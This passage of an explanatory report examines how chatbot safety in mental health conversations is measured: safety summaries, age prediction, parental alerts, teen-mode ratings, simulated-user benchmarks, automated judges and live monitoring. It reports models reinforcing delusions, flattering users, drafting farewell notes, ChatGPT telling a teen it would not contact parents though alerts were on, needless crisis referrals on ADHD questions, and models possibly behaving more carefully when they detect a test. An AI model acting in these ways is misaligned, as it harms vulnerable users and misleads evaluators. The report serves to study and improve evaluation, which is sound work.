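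OpenAI tests for the same problem with offline evaluations, typically very long conversations into which staff have inserted bad replies from past models, according to its *GPT-5.1 System Card*. In October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that means the share of conversations that went well, up to one in twenty of these deliberately difficult cases could still have gone wrong.

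### Safety summaries

When a user starts a new chat, the model may no longer see what they said before. A user might say on Monday that they want to die, then open a new chat on Wednesday and ask for information that would seem harmless from anyone else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the safety summary, which is meant to address this problem.

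A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. If a later conversation raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the notes to respond more carefully, perhaps by withholding details or suggesting support. The notes are separate from ordinary memory, which stores things like a user's job or favourite food. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time", but its announcement does not give the number of days.

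The company reported these gains in how often its models gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

As with the clinicians' ratings, OpenAI published only the relative change, not the starting rates. If the 50% figure is a relative increase, the model previously gave the safe response in at most two thirds of the long conversations, because a 50% gain on anything higher would exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, the earlier rate across conversations was at most 72%. The tests used difficult cases, so everyday performance was probably better.

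In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect later chats. If a note records a novelist's research as a personal crisis, ChatGPT may be needlessly guarded the next time the novelist asks about medicine. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes, but few users have notes, so a problem that affects only them would barely change an average over ordinary users.

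Users cannot avoid this system by turning memory off. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that safety features may still draw on limited context from earlier conversations, and that the company may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days. OpenAI does not say that this limit also applies to the notes. Using earlier context has a reasonable purpose, since a person in crisis might switch memory off to get a different answer. But someone who discloses suicidal thoughts cannot know how long the note will last, and might say less as a result.

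### Break reminders and reminders that the chatbot is a machine

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and Character.AI notifies users after an hour. These reminders are meant to interrupt an absorbing conversation long enough for the user to notice how late it is. Published evidence that they work is hard to find.

For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, sent nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT's teen version and saw two break reminders. Each appeared in a single chat of more than 150 messages, or roughly an hour and a half. Testers who sent close to 400 prompts over three hours saw none, apparently because the prompts were spread over several chats. A teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could therefore spend an evening on ChatGPT without seeing a reminder.

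Other experiments suggest indirectly that break reminders could matter. De Freitas and colleagues found that a single sentence could change how long people stayed after saying goodbye, but those people had already decided to leave, while a break reminder reaches people who have not. Zhao and colleagues found that participants became slightly less lonely when they were completely blocked from using AI assistants, but a reminder does not block access.

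A developer could test whether reminders help heavy users by showing them to a random half and comparing how late the two groups stay online and how they feel a month later. Counting dismissed reminders would not be enough, since someone might close one and still go to bed ten minutes earlier.

The evidence on disclosing that a chatbot is an AI is slightly better, but discouraging. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice affected people's judgement of a dispute just as much when they believed it came from an AI as when they believed it came from a person. Most people who grow attached to a chatbot already know that it is a machine, so a reminder adds little. Disclosure may do more for a child, or for someone who has begun to believe that the AI is conscious.

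A notice that the user is talking to software can also conflict with the rest of the conversation. In the Institute's test, ChatGPT denied having feelings when testers asked directly. But it told one tester that its favourite colour was "Probably deep blue". It told another, whose friends had said the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A notice does little to counter replies like these. Training the model to stop claiming preferences and feelings would be a more direct remedy.

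### Predicting a user's age

Stricter rules for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. A child can type in a false date of birth, so in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would use a model to estimate age. The estimate is based on the user's stated age, how old the account is, when they are active, how they use ChatGPT and what they talk about. If the model estimates that someone is probably under 18, ChatGPT switches to the teen version.

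The model can mistake a minor for an adult, which leaves the child without the extra protection, or mistake an adult for a minor, which restricts someone entitled to the full product. Making the system more cautious reduces the first error and increases the second. The table shows this trade-off for a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults put in teen mode | Adults as a share of teen mode |
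|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of minors, misjudges 2% of adults | 20,000 | 18,000 | 18% |
| Catches 95% of minors, misjudges 10% of adults | 5,000 | 90,000 | 49% |

The stricter setting protects 15,000 more minors and restricts 72,000 more adults. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what teen mode restricts. Few adults will mind if it only makes replies more careful, but an adult who wants to discuss abuse frankly could lose something important if it prevents that.

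Adults misclassified as minors can correct the mistake by proving their age through an outside verification service. This reduces their privacy, because someone who uses ChatGPT to discuss their mental health must now identify themselves to another company to regain access. Some will refuse, and others may lack suitable documents. Predicting age also requires software to analyse what people talk about and when. Collecting more information about everyone would improve the predictions, but most users are adults who gain nothing from this.

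An adult wrongly placed in teen mode may complain to the developer, but a 14-year-old with an adult account has good reason not to report the mistake. A developer that adjusted its system in response to complaints would therefore gradually let more minors use adult accounts.

The Institute tested for this second problem by registering several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and using them as young teenagers might. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about school lockers, puberty and summer camps, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The accounts were new and the test lasted only a week, so OpenAI's system might have moved them later, although a direct statement that the user is 13 is about as strong a signal as it will get. Common Sense Media (2026) similarly criticised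 Grok for poor identification of users under 18.

### Parental controls and alerts

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let a parent link their account to a teenager's. The parent can change some settings and set Quiet Hours, during which the app does not work, but cannot read the conversations by default. If OpenAI's system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, the parent may receive an alert with only the information needed to protect the teenager, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

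These parental controls only work for teenagers whose parents have linked an account. Linking is voluntary, and the teenager can undo it at any time. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls fail to help most families because people do not understand or adopt them. Teenagers can also get around Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on their device.

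To see what would trigger an alert, the Institute set up more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent's. For up to an hour, testers played teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed or had an eating disorder, and they spoke openly from the start. No parent account received an alert. The Institute's wider testing, which lasted for weeks, produced four alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The other two, sent after the teen version launched in August 2026, came within an hour, but neither showed when the conversation had taken place.

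The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. OpenAI offered a different explanation, telling the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active.

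OpenAI's objection has some merit. The accounts that received alerts had been in use for weeks, well past the three hours, so a delayed activation would produce much the same pattern as alerts that depend on an account's history. But the Institute found in its records that some of the accounts without alerts had been linked for longer than three hours, though it did not say how many. Repeating the test with accounts linked a day earlier would show which explanation is right. Parents who link an account because they are already worried would get no alerts for the first few hours, and OpenAI disclosed this on its help page only after the test.

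The Institute reports much faster responses from some of the AI mental health apps for teenagers that it has tested, where explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A small specialised service can do this more easily than one with a billion users. But Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) rated one of the most popular AI mental health apps an unacceptable risk.

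Alerting a parent is not always right, either. One of the Institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and said that contacting him would put her in danger. In another conversation, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact their parents, even though alerts were turned on. A teenager who believed this and then found out that a parent had received an alert might never confide in a chatbot or a school counsellor again.

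### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and features for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT is not supposed to use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or suggest that it has feelings. As part of the launch, OpenAI extended parental alerts to eating disorders, starting on 10 September.

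OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of the company's own tests for users under 18: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI again built these tests from some of its hardest real examples.

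In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute nevertheless rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company can offer them a safe version. The institute had run the same prompts before and after the launch. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that replies to 201 of its 390 mental health prompts should include a crisis resource, such as a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows what ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts contained.

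| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

With 201 prompts, chance could easily explain the three-point fall in replies with any resource. It could less easily explain the ten-point fall in replies with a hotline, most of which came from prompts about depression, other mood problems, mania and psychosis. For depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, though 88% of replies still offered some resource. The Institute requires 95% for severe harms, and ChatGPT missed that standard on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania. Missing it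 on any one of these is enough for the lowest rating on child safety.

ChatGPT also named a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the psychiatrists thought none of these questions called for one. Teenagers who see a helpline every time they mention trouble concentrating may ignore it when they need it.

The share of replies to serious prompts that contained a question also fell, from almost all before the launch to 13% afterwards. These questions had often checked on the teenager's immediate safety. A rule against prolonging conversations could have had this side effect, though the test does not show why the questions became less common. ChatGPT had mostly dropped the questions a doctor would ask, but many of its replies still ended with an offer to keep chatting. During one conversation about hearing voices, the app interrupted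 to ask which of two replies the tester preferred.

The results do not show that teen mode itself caused the decline. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, and it released Astra during the second. The Institute did not measure how often its raters agreed, and all its accounts were in the San Francisco area. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, so the Institute is not wholly independent of the companies it assesses, though its verdict was still harshly critical.

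OpenAI's improving scores and the Institute's rating can both be accurate because they measure different things. OpenAI mainly checks whether a reply contains something it should not, and the Institute agreed that ChatGPT did not directly help testers harm themselves. Its reviewers found much of the advice clinically sound and in some areas better than before. In one exchange, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old with an eating disorder hide her behaviour from her mother. The Institute mainly objected that replies left out things such as a phone number or a question about whether the teenager was safe.

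## Tests with simulated users

Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute sent nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT's teen version, and a developer comparing several candidate models would have to repeat that work for each one. Simulated users greatly reduce that work. One language model plays a person in distress, the model under test answers, and another model grades the transcript, so nobody in a real crisis has to take part. The results are useful only if the simulated person behaves enough like a real one and the grading model detects what a clinician would notice.

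### How the method works

The VERA-MH benchmark for conversations about suicide, for example, has three steps: simulating conversations, judging them and rating the model (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026). Staff at Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed it and published the code. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version's judgments with those of clinicians.

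The process begins with personas, which describe the people a language model will play. Clinicians wrote ten personas for the comparison study. Each included an age, a gender, an ethnicity, symptoms, one of four levels of suicide risk (from none to immediate), and how openly the person would talk about suicidal thoughts.

A program then passes messages between the two models. The simulated user receives the persona as hidden instructions and writes an opening message. The chatbot sees only that message, as it would with a real person, and the simulated user answers its reply in character. Bentley and colleagues stopped each conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words, always ending on a chatbot reply so that the chatbot could respond to a late disclosure. They ran 90 conversations using three chatbots, three models playing the user and ten personas.

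Next, an automated judge reads each transcript and fills in a form. VERA-MH's rubric covers whether the chatbot noticed possible danger, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of what an AI can do. On each point the chatbot can show best practice, fall short without much potential for harm, or do something potentially harmful. The rating is based on the worst mistake, so a chatbot that gives no crisis contact when one is needed fails on guiding the user to human help, even if the rest of its reply is kind.

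Finally, clinicians grade the same transcripts without knowing which chatbot wrote the replies. They also rate how realistic the simulated user was and how much danger the user seemed to be in. Researchers can then check the judge and the personas against these ratings before testing new models.

### Why one message is not enough

Single-turn tests can miss errors that develop over a conversation, as a harmless example shows. Someone asks a chatbot whether to water a cactus, and it suggests a little water this week. The user reports that the plant looks happier and proposes watering it again on Wednesday, and the chatbot agrees. A few messages later the user is watering every other day, and by the twelfth message the chatbot is drawing up a daily schedule. If a single-turn test asked the same chatbot in a new chat whether a cactus needs water every day, it would say no, and the test would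 record a correct answer.

An average score for a whole conversation can hide behaviour that worsens as the conversation goes on. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, found that conversations with almost the same average level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. If a judge scores flattery from 0 to 3, a conversation that stays at 1 has the same average as one that climbs steadily from 0 to 2. A developer needs scores for individual turns to tell them apart.

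### Transluce's evaluation

On 31 August 2026, Transluce published the largest independent evaluation of this kind so far. It tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult borderline cases. They held more than 50,000 conversations with the models, an average of about 650 per variant, and each conversation averaged about 20 messages. Automated judges scored the transcripts for 14 behaviours, some helpful and some harmful.

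The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce reused its personas across models, so easier simulated users are unlikely to explain the improvement. The 36% result shows that a recent release date does not guarantee a low rate. Because many of the personas were borderline cases, these percentages do not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

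Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they more often helped the user reach human support. The remaining problems mostly arose when the user asked for help with a practical task. They still helped with creative writing when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide. In a few cases, the models helped with preparations for death, such as farewell notes to relatives.

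A request for a story resembles many harmless requests, and assistants are trained to complete tasks. Refusing every story about suicide would deny help to novelists and people writing about a loss. Transluce therefore counts creative writing as a grey area. Its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models are poor at noticing when such a request is about the user (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*).

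Models also increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A model might urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. This is some improvement on older models, which were more likely to give the harmful content without expressing concern. But such a reply would pass a test that only checked for a helpline, so the judge has to score the support and the harmful help separately.

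Most outside researchers test models through an API, which lets programmers send text to a model without using the app. Transluce used its special access to OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's systems to compare the apps with the API. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer, even though they run extra software around the model. Transluce could not make this comparison for older models such as GPT-4o, which were no longer available in their developers' apps. Its figures for those models come from the API and may not match what people experienced at the time.

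According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns rather than the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. It has released a dataset describing them, along with a disclosure of the conditions it worked under. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that Schwettmann helped write.

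### Four benchmarks compared

Like VERA-MH, the *K-Bench* benchmark uses simulated users, but it covers self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide. The benchmark DelusionEval, by Moore and colleagues, uses real conversations. *DistressBench* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, uses conversations about suicide and self-harm written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors.

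| Benchmark | What the model faces | Check on the grading | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 90 conversations with ten simulated users | Judge's agreement with clinicians: 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect | Chatbots failed to ask properly about suicidal thoughts or safety in half the conversations |
| K-Bench | 200 simulated users, each in a conversation of up to 20 turns | Judge matched clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items | Most models were supportive, but they differed greatly in how well they asked about danger |
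| DelusionEval | 589 excerpts from 18 people's real chats | Judge was right on 77.9% of messages in an earlier check | Longer histories led to worse replies |
| DistressBench | 718 conversations in 23 categories | Clinicians' labels for individual turns were too inconsistent to use | Models that recognised distress still left out the expected action in 35.3% of cases |

VERA-MH and K-Bench both found weaknesses in how chatbots explore a user's risk. In VERA-MH, the automated judge rated 45 of 90 conversations potentially harmful because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Only two received that rating for sharing harmful information. On K-Bench's scale of 0 to 100, 125 model configurations averaged 99.8 on basic clinical judgement but 79.9 on exploring risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A model can therefore sound like a good listener without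 finding out whether someone is in immediate danger.

*DistressBench* reports that even the strongest model failed to offer the expected crisis resource in 15.9% of the conversations in which it had recognised distress. Most replies that lacked the expected resource still offered some route to help. For example, the model may have suggested talking to a friend when the clinicians wanted a local crisis line.

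DelusionEval uses fixed user messages from real conversations instead of simulating a user. Moore and colleagues give a model the conversation up to a certain user message, ask it to write the next reply, then grade that reply and discard it. For the next user message, they return to the original log, including what the original chatbot said. Every model therefore faces the same conversation, and the results don't depend on how realistic a simulated user is.

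The drawback of DelusionEval is that the user cannot react to a better reply. If the new model gently questions a delusion, the next excerpt still follows from the old chatbot's praise of it. DelusionEval therefore tests whether a model can recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether the model would have let it go wrong in the first place. A test with a simulated user can show that.

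Every model that Moore and colleagues tested reinforced delusions less often than the original chatbots had. The original replies did so in 86.2% of cases, compared with 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But the models did worse with longer conversation histories. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of such an effect could come from models imitating the old chatbot's bad replies. After the researchers adjusted for how often the behaviour had already appeared, each extra 100 messages still added about 4 percentage points to the rate of delusional replies.

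*DistressBench* also found lower scores for exchanges of several turns (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%). The paper does not try to explain the gap because clinicians could not agree well enough on which individual replies had failed. A supplement of 20 transcripts, each about 40 turns long, records only whether each conversation contained a violation.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

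A model can do well on one behaviour in DelusionEval and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, had the lowest rate of sycophancy of any model tested, at 9.9%, and reinforced delusions in only about 13% of replies. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in just 5.0% of the cases that called for it, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. This makes it a poor choice for a developer worried about suicide, despite its low rate of sycophancy.

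Combining many behaviours into one score can hide such differences. On *K-Bench*, GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, while Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk. One configuration of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked 91st overall but 41st on risk. The overall score includes ethics, cultural competence and psychological knowledge, on which nearly every model does well, so a serious weakness in asking about danger lowers it only slightly.

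Two tests may also reward opposite behavior. K-Bench gives credit for questions about the user's safety and circumstances. A model that has learned not to prolong conversations may ask fewer such questions, as ChatGPT did after its teen version launched. It could score better on a test of engagement hooks and worse on K-Bench.

Percentages can differ simply because the tests count different things. DelusionEval reports the share of replies that contain a behaviour, while Transluce reports the share of conversations that do. If a model reinforced a delusion in 5% of its replies, independently each time, about 40% of its ten-reply conversations would contain at least one such reply.

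Mpathic, a company that assesses AI in sensitive conversations, uses trained psychologists, rather than a language model, to play the user. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in these tests many systems did fairly well when the risk was explicit, but almost all struggled with less obvious signs. All of them did worse on eating disorders. Leading AI developers pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such problems exist, but other tests have also found that systems struggle with subtle signs.

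### Tests in developers' system cards

Developers now use similar methods before release. OpenAI's recent system cards, including the one for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, report dynamic tests of mental health conversations, in which a simulated user responds to what the model has just written, often to try to draw out a bad reply. OpenAI uses these tests alongside fixed conversations that contain inserted bad replies.

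Anthropic runs the same two kinds of test. In its audits for sycophancy, one Claude model plays out a scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, and another grades the transcript. Anthropic also has new models continue real conversations that an older Claude model handled badly.

OpenAI and Anthropic each write their own personas and rubrics, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Transluce's evaluation is more useful for comparing the two because it tested both companies' models with the same simulated users. Internal tests, however, let a developer check a candidate model that outsiders have never seen and fix problems before users encounter them.

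### How realistic simulated users are

The clinicians in the VERA-MH study found the simulated users only moderately convincing. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the users an average of 3.4 for how realistically they presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians' most common complaint was that the users repeated themselves. In one of the 90 conversations, the model playing the user refused the role.

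A more serious problem was that the simulated users often failed to follow their personas. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and when they did not, the user usually seemed to be in less danger than planned. Ratings of openness about suicidal thoughts matched only 36.5% of the time, while random guessing would have matched about a third of the time if the personas were spread evenly across the three levels of openness. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benchmark worse at representing guarded users, who are the hardest to recognise. If a user meant to drop hints speaks frankly instead, the test will make a chatbot look more perceptive than it is.

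*K-Bench* tested the realism of its simulated users by converting short passages of their text into lists of numbers that represent meaning and style, then measuring how close these were to passages from real users. The two sets overlapped substantially. But the real passages came from 50 spoken conversations with a chatbot called Amanda, and the studies they came from had excluded anyone at risk. The comparison therefore supports the realism of K-Bench's ordinary conversations but provides little evidence of how realistically its simulated users behave in a crisis, which is the situation the benchmark is for.

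Transluce's data on real use should help with this, because it comes from people who discussed their mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. But a simulated user normally keeps answering until the program stops it, so a test of this kind would miss that someone who feels dismissed may close the app after the second message. The language model playing the user may also accept advice more readily than a frightened person would, because developers train such models to be cooperative.

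Real logs avoid these problems but introduce others. DelusionEval draws on only 18 people, who contributed between 3 and 99 excerpts each. Moore and colleagues repeated their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out one person each time, and the direction of the results did not change, so it is unlikely that one unusual user produced them. The group is still not representative, since all 18 had reported being harmed.

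### What automated judges miss

VERA-MH and DelusionEval both check their judges against people, but a good agreement score can conceal important errors. Bentley and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like the kappa that measures agreement between clinicians:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is how often raters disagree and D_e is how often they would disagree by chance. Three clinicians graded each conversation on five points, which gives 1,350 pairs of ratings. They disagreed in 229 pairs, or 17%. Given how often they used each rating, they would have disagreed by chance in about 72% of pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 17/72, or about 0.76, close to the 0.77 that Bentley and colleagues report.

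The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was higher, at 0.81. Similarly, in K-Bench the judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. These results don't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician, because the judge was compared with the majority and the clinicians with each other. A majority is more accurate than any one of its members, so it is easier to agree with.

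A judge can agree with the majority of a panel of clinicians more often than the clinicians agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are. If clinicians are each independently right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, two of them agree in 74.5% of cases, while a majority of three is right in about 94%. A judge that is also right 85% of the time agrees with that majority in about 80.8% of cases (0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.06), roughly 6 percentage points more. When Bentley and colleagues instead treated the judge as a fourth rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. That is still a good result for an automated judge that can grade thousands of transcripts overnight.

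The judges did worse at detecting potential harm, the task that matters most for safety. Depending on which language model was the judge, it detected between 77% and 85% of the cases that clinicians had rated potentially harmful by consensus. The main judge, GPT-4o, also raised false alarms about as often as it missed harm, so the overall failure rate it measured was close to the clinicians' rate. A developer could use such a judge to compare two models, but it would be risky to assume that every conversation it passed was safe, so clinicians should read some of those too.

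Automated judges can miss more when they grade answers outside a structured safety test. Li, Yao and colleagues had experts evaluate answers to mental health questions in a large study, *CounselBench* (2026), and found that automated judges overrated the answers and overlooked safety problems the experts had noticed. VERA-MH's form may help because it asks about 30 specific points. A judge is more likely to notice a missing crisis number when asked whether the answer includes one than when asked only whether the answer was good.

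A judge might also favour replies from its own model family. GPT-4o agreed with clinicians most closely when grading its own conversations (0.92) and least closely when grading Gemini 3's (0.71). But clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, and other judges showed a similar pattern, so GPT-4o's replies may have been easier to grade. Bentley and colleagues recommend combining judges from several companies. K-Bench uses GPT-4o both to play the user and to judge the transcript, which keeps conditions constant but means both steps could have the same blind spots.

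### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects signs of a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Simulated users give it clues when they repeat themselves or reveal a new symptom in every message. Real logs can contain clues too. Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented ones to protect privacy, but the software sometimes supplied a full name with a professional title. They warn that this looks odd in a casual chat and could suggest to a model that it is being evaluated.

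None of the four benchmarks measures how much this affects its scores. Researchers could test this by running the same conversations with and without obvious clues and comparing the replies. If a model were less careful without the clues, its published score would be too favourable.

A separate problem is that developers can train on published test material, deliberately or by collecting it from the web with other data. A model might then do well on those cases without being safer in new ones. VERA-MH's code is public, and Transluce has released its personas, rubrics and transcripts, so other researchers can check the work. *K-Bench* keeps its conversations, persona instructions and scoring examples private to prevent such training, but this means an outside clinician cannot read a transcript and dispute its score. A developer could use both kinds of benchmark and be suspicious if a new model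 improved only on the public one.

### Apps, interfaces and silent updates

K-Bench and DelusionEval test models through an API, while most people use an app. The app may add its own instructions, memory of earlier chats and a classifier that moves a sensitive conversation to another model. These additions could make replies safer or more dangerous. In K-Bench, for example, adding instructions to act therapeutically improved how models handled risk in 24 of 61 comparisons and made it worse in 37. The weakest models improved the most, including an IBM model whose score rose by 18 points. Giving models more time to reason before answering helped in 9 of 30 comparisons and hurt in 21.

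*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, using 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Two people graded the conversations. The paper concluded that API tests are not enough to assess a chatbot's real-world effects. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, escalated less and reinforced delusions less, but it still showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour.

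Transluce's finding that apps are not generally safer is consistent with this, because an app could be safer for one model and less safe for another, with little difference on average. The audit covered two models from one company and only 14 scenarios, so it cannot show how large the gap usually is. Transluce tested far more conversations but needed the companies' permission. Both results suggest that a developer should test the complete product, including its memory and system prompt, before release.

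DelusionEval may show some of the same effect. When Moore and colleagues gave the old conversations to GPT-4o through the API, it reinforced delusions in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original logs, most of which came from GPT-4o. Memory or other features of the app may have made the original replies worse. But the researchers had deliberately chosen excerpts of bad chatbot behavior, so the same system would probably have reinforced delusions less often on a second attempt too.

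Models can also change without a change of name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that the same API endpoint, the address where programmers send requests to a particular model, behaved in completely opposite ways in tests two months apart. By the second test, the earlier result no longer described the model people were using. Moore and colleagues recorded the date-stamped version of each model they tested, so others can repeat the work for as long as the developer keeps that version available. People who test an app often have no version to record, so they need to note the date of the test and repeat it regularly.

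## Detecting rare harms in live use

Once real people talk to a new version of a chatbot, its developer no longer has to rely on simulated users. The developer can compare randomly chosen groups in an A/B test before launch and monitor everyone's conversations afterwards. Both methods detect common events well, such as a thumbs-down. But mental health crises are so rare that a test of ordinary size may include only a handful, and their worst consequences usually happen outside the app.

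### What live data can show

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so with enough participants it can show that a version caused a change in a measured outcome. Production monitoring, which tracks the product after release, covers far more people for much longer but usually has no comparison group. If suicidal messages become more common in January, the cause could be an update, the season or a news story that attracted new users.

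OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that live measurements can show how common a risk is and how users' behaviour shifts, which its deliberately difficult offline tests cannot. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in a live experiment and said it would investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI also reported no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in live testing of GPT-5.5 Instant. It did not include the number of participants in these statements, so readers cannot tell whether the experiments could have detected an increase.

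Between offline tests and live experiments, developers can test a new model on prompts from past conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content on prompts that resembled ordinary traffic, taken from users' conversations with identifying details removed. This method exposes nobody to an untested model, but it cannot show how people would react to the new replies.

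Live data, like referral scores, cannot show whether a person followed a suggestion to get help. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about the death of Sophie Rottenberg. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line to her, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of a crisis or of unusual attachment in a given week. The last column of the table applies those rates to one billion weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's current audience.

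| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added. OpenAI called these figures initial estimates and warned that they could change substantially as its methods improved.

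The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave figures of 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Later, in February 2026, OpenAI raised its count of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new percentages.

These signs are not diagnoses. A message about being chosen by God could come from someone in a manic episode, a religious person or a novelist, and a clinician would need to know how the person sleeps, behaves and normally talks to tell them apart. The true number could also be higher, because many people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot. The estimates are not evidence that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, since any group of a billion people includes many who are unwell.

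*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures for Claude, based on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076%, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or inventing information. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

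The 0.076% is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot might mislead someone. A language model labelled the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but it could still have confused "moderate" with "severe".

### How large an A/B test has to be

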